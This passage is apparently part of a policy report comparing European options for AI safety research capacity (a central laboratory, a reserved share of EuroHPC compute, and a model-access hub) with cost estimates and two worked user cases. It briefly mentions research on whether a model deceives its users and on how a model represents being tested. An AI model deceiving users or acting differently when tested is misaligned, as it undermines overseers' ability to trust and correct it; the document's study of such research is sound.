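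Among the projects governments have started, the European Frontier AI Initiative is the closest to any of these laboratories. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* says that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch it in early 2026. By July, the AI Office had held one expert meeting and was still prioritizing the recommendations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The experts put more weight on private investment, energy and computing than on a public laboratory.

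The Commission has moved faster on a single model. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model will have more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026). Holding it in memory at one byte per parameter would take at least five of JUPITER's GPUs, just more than the four that a typical university project uses.

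### Machine time for outside researchers

The Commission responded to von der Leyen's promise by launching the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. RAISE has no building, and a Commission director quoted in Science|Business (2025) described its job as "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. Its pilot offers €107 million in research grants, and another €600 million from the EU's research programme will pay for Gigafactory time. At €2 per GPU hour, the €600 million would buy 300 million hours, or about 6,800 GPUs running for five years. Projects that already have EU funding would get priority, according to *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*.

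Critics at the launch said the sums were too small and the process too slow. Science|Business calculated that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at EMBL, pointed out that projects running in 2025 had fixed their plans before ChatGPT existed and could hardly change them. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said she wanted to let scientists change their plans partway through a project. The Commission plans a larger version of RAISE from 2028.

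In October 2026 RAISE opened a single entry point where researchers can look for data, computing power and expertise (EGI, *RAISE Hub*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Mistral and NVIDIA were among the first organisations to pledge support, which can include access to models (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). But the grants mostly serve scientists who use AI in fields such as materials and climate research. A safety group would have to win one to get priority on the machines.

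In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations suggested a more ambitious RAISE, with a central team of its own researchers alongside projects at universities. RAISE would have been the main user of the public share of the Gigafactories. Until the Gigafactories opened, its teams could have used the AI Factories and rented machines. It would have been independent of the Commission so it could set its own salaries. The Commission chose the cheaper design without a central institute.

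Bas and Acelas, writing for a Spanish-language organisation that studies catastrophic risks, wanted to help small safety projects directly. They found that EuroHPC's smallest AI grant in 2024 was 28,000 GPU hours, while a Stanford team had needed only 24 to fine-tune Alpaca, a small model. EuroHPC also let projects spend only a tenth of their computing time running finished models, which is most of what an evaluation does. Bas and Acelas recommended a minimum grant of about 200 node hours and no limit on running models.

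They also proposed a fund of computing time that the AI Office could give out at its discretion, mostly to universities and independent evaluators. The fund would include paid credits for closed models, since many developers would not put theirs on EuroHPC's machines. They did not set a budget, but as a guide, €10 million would buy 5 million GPU hours at €2 each, enough for a hundred projects of 50,000 hours each.

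More small grants would mean more applications to check. Bas and Acelas suggest standard software that lets users set themselves up, a wider pool of reviewers, and AI Factories that specialise in fields such as safety. They point to a cluster run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which lets users change their plans and has supported more than a hundred papers. That count is weak evidence of the cluster's effect, but it suggests that a small team can manage many projects.

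Developers are wary of the AI Office because it is a regulator, and the Office is short of staff. Either problem could limit the fund. The Office could avoid both by paying for the fund and letting an independent panel choose the projects.

### Model access and inspection

In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that a public programme should pay for researchers to use existing models. They wrote about the US research resource, but their design would work in Europe. One public platform would connect researchers to models on its own machines and on companies' machines, and a researcher could spend the same budget on either. Researchers could use most models easily but would have to apply to use the more dangerous ones.

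Their argument was mainly about cost. They estimated that one published study of bias in GPT-3 had needed about $24 of model use, based on 10,000 questions and answers of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) each, at six cents per thousand tokens. For $9.5 million, the price of training one large model at the time, every doctoral student in AI in the United States could have had $500 of model use. Evaluations of today's AI agents cost far more. A test that produces a billion tokens would cost €15,000 if the developer charged €15 per million, still less than six months' salary for a postdoctoral researcher.

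Anderljung and colleagues expected that getting companies to take part would be the hardest step. They suggested starting with models from universities, paying companies to take part and reassuring them with strong security. OpenAI later gave the US pilot credits for its models, which suggests that companies will provide ordinary use fairly readily, but the credits did not let anyone inspect a model's internals. Like cloud vouchers, payments for model use would also send public money to the largest companies.

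The EU is now planning something similar for security work, after the dispute over Claude Mythos. The Commission and ENISA aim to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026 on how developers should give access to powerful models, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. By 2027 the Commission also wants criteria for independent evaluators who test models before release. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the blueprint will cover national authorities and researchers, and will set out what the EU should do if a foreign government cuts off access to a model. The Commission may also buy access jointly with member states. Because the planned access is for cybersecurity, it is unclear whether a team studying if a model deceives its users would qualify.

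Some safety advocates think these arrangements address the wrong problem, because the world already has enough research to know that companies are taking serious risks but lacks an inspector with the power to stop them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments could create one on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. National safety institutes would first test models, then agree on common safeguards, check that countries follow them, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries that refused could lose the right to import advanced chips.

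Belfield thinks chips make inspection practical because few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, compared with at least six for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. But he expects the inspection agency to take years or decades to build, and the US government currently opposes international regulation. Inspectors would also need good tests and people who know how to run them, and both come from the research the other plans would fund. Belfield sees no conflict between the agency and those plans, since he also proposes a joint laboratory led by the United States.

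### Three arrangements and their price

For someone who wants to do safety research, these plans amount to three arrangements. An inspection agency would not take applications from researchers, so it matters here mainly because it could force developers to open their models.

- In a central laboratory, one organisation owns the machines, employs most of the researchers and trains its own models.
- With a reserved share, safety researchers apply for a fixed part of the public time on EuroHPC's machines, such as the 1 per cent reserve described earlier.
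- In an access hub, a small central office signs contracts with developers, and specialists in each member country test the models under those contracts.

To compare the hub with the other two arrangements, suppose ten small countries each pay for three specialists at €180,000 a year, one working in the central office and two at home. Lawyers, secure workstations and travel might add €1 million a year. The table is based on the assumption that governments pay the whole cost of the laboratory and that the small state contributes 0.25 per cent, equal to its share of EU income.

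| Arrangement | Closest proposals | Total cost per year | Small state's cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory | Juijn and colleagues, Brundage, Abecassis and colleagues | €10.5 billion | €26 million |
| Reserved share | RAISE, Bas and Acelas's computing fund | €3 million for 1.5 million GPU hours | €7,500, through the EU budget |
| Access hub | Anderljung and colleagues, the EU's access blueprint | €6.4 million | €640,000 |

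### A university group studying a model's internals

Five researchers studying how a trillion-parameter open-weight model represents the idea that somebody is testing it would need sixteen GPUs to run the model. They would probably explore it for eight hours a day over 120 days, which comes to about 15,000 GPU hours. Recording the model's internal values and training software to find patterns in them might take another 15,000. They would also need tens of terabytes of storage for the recordings.

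| | Central laboratory | Reserved share | Access hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 30,000, under five minutes of the whole machine | 30,000, from one grant | None, unless the hub runs a shared copy of the model |
| Waiting time | Until about 2030 | Up to three months, or days for a small urgent grant | Weeks, once the hub exists |
| Model access | Any open-weight model, plus the laboratory's own models and their training data | Any open-weight model | Any model the hub runs, and closed models only as far as developers allow |
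| Say in decisions | None directly, since programme directors choose projects | None directly, since reviewers choose projects | Can suggest models and tests through its national team |
| Cost | Free to the group, which might have to move | Free to the group, about €60,000 for the funder | Free to the group, about €28,000 for the funder if ten groups share a copy |
| What could block it | Governments never agree to build it, or no programme covers the topic | Long queues, too little storage, or no reserve at all | The hub has no GPUs |

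If the laboratory took as long as the Gigafactories, 43 months, and governments announced it in January 2027, it would open in August 2030. The group could start earlier on rented machines, but it could do that without the laboratory. The laboratory's advantage would be a strong model with known training data.

The reserved share fits the group best because it needs no permission from a developer, and most of it already exists. The group can apply to AI for Science now, and 30,000 GPU hours is a modest request. A reserve would shorten the wait and protect the group from a surge of applications in other fields, but each job would still have to queue. Researchers who need to see one result before trying the next idea cannot wait 40 hours between attempts, so the grant should include a standing booking of sixteen GPUs during working hours.

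A shared copy of the model could be cheaper still. Bas and Acelas list the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that lets outside researchers read the internal values of large models and fine-tune them. Without sharing, each team would load its own copy, which would sit idle between experiments. One copy on sixteen GPUs costs about €280,000 a year at €2 an hour per GPU. If ten groups shared it, each would cost less than half as much as a group with its own grant. The groups might slow one another down at busy times, and a group that wanted to retrain the whole model would still need its own machines.

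An AI Factory could run a shared copy on its existing GPUs and leave the hub to deal with developers, so no new organisation would be needed.

### A small state's team testing a closed model

The second user is a team of three evaluators from a country of two million people. They want to test a closed model before its release, including whether its safeguards work in their own language. They have five tests, each taking about 700 GPU hours. Running each test twice on an open-weight model to find mistakes in the tests would take about 7,000 GPU hours, worth €14,000. The final tests would run on the developer's machines.

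| | Central laboratory | Reserved share | Access hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 7,000 for practice, easily available | 7,000 for practice, from an urgent grant | 7,000 for practice, from EuroHPC or a rented cluster |
| Waiting time | Until about 2030 | Days for the machines, no limit for the model | Perhaps five months or more for the first contract, then the start of each test period |
| Model access | The laboratory's own models | None beyond open-weight models | Black-box before release, and possibly fine-tuning |
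| Say in decisions | One seat among about thirty members | A seat on EuroHPC's board, with little weight | One of ten founding members |
| Cost per year | €26 million, plus the team's salaries | About €7,500, plus the team's salaries | €640,000, including the team's salaries |
| What could block it | Companies see the laboratory as a competitor | The developer ignores the request | Developers refuse, or the US government forbids access |

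Three evaluators would cost €540,000 a year wherever they worked, so the hub adds only about €100,000 to what the state would pay to employ them itself. In return, a developer would deal with one office instead of ten small teams. The five-month figure comes from ENISA's wait for Mythos. A hub might have a shorter wait because it could not fine anyone, but it might also have a longer one, since ENISA had the Commission's support.

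A central laboratory could make it harder for the state to test other companies' models, because developers would be handing unreleased models to an organisation building rivals to them. The laboratory could keep its evaluators separate from its model builders, but outsiders would have to trust that the separation worked. Brundage's plan avoids this problem because the companies would belong to the project, though that also makes it the least likely plan to happen.

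More machine time would not help the team much. It needs fewer hours than a single university project, and even all the GPUs in JUPITER would not give it access to a closed model. Reserved time is still useful for practice before the test period begins.

The state's influence in the hub would depend on what its team contributed. If the team wrote tests in a language no other member covered, the state could reasonably insist that the hub run them on every model. The same three people would have little control over the programme of a laboratory with 3,000 staff.

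### Which to choose

If open-weight models stay within a few months of the frontier and at least some developers will sign contracts, neither user needs the central laboratory. The university group should use the existing network and ask for a reserve. The small state should help set up a hub and rely on EuroHPC, which it already pays for through the EU budget, for most of the machine time. Together, the reserve and the hub would cost about €9.4 million a year, less than a thousandth of the laboratory's budget.

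A state with €10 million to spend over five years could do both and have money left. Its place in the hub would cost €3.2 million. The remaining €6.8 million would buy about 680,000 GPU hours a year at €2 each. If the state bought them at a large Gigafactory, where 60 per cent of the time comes as hardware, they would support about thirteen projects like the university group's every year. Few countries of two million people have that many safety groups, so the state would do better to spend some of the money on researchers.

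The university group would need a different arrangement if it wanted to train a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU hours, as much as the reserve provides in 46 years. Only a laboratory or a Gigafactory could provide that, and at €2 per GPU hour the run would cost about €138 million.

Developers might stop releasing open-weight models, as Abecassis and colleagues expect. That would leave the group studying older and older models, but it alone would not justify a €31.5 billion laboratory. Training Mistral Large 4 took about 5.8 million GPU hours, worth roughly €12 million. Even if failed attempts and earlier experiments raised the cost fivefold, Europe could replace a model of that class for about €58 million, and the EUROPA consortium is already working on a smaller one.

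The hub depends almost entirely on developers agreeing to give it access to their models. If none had signed after 18 months, ten countries would be paying 30 specialists who had no closed models to test. The countries should agree in advance what would happen in that case. The staff could test open-weight models, or work for the Commission as independent experts when it uses its powers under Article 92. If governments created an inspection agency like Belfield's, the hub's staff would be obvious people to hire, and the state would no longer need developers' consent to test their models.

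The laboratory becomes the better choice if Europe loses access to both closed and open-weight models, because its own models would then be the only strong ones that European researchers could study. It would still have to open soon, because the cost of a leading cluster is rising quickly. CFG's budget for chips and networking is €18 billion (about $20.5 billion), which matches what Abecassis and colleagues project the leading cluster will cost in 2028. If spending kept growing at the same rate, the leading cluster would cost about $74 billion in 2030, and the laboratory would have little more than a quarter of that. The projection is rough, but a two-year delay would clearly matter. The laboratory would also need American chips, and a US government that had just cut Europe off from American models might well refuse to export the chips.
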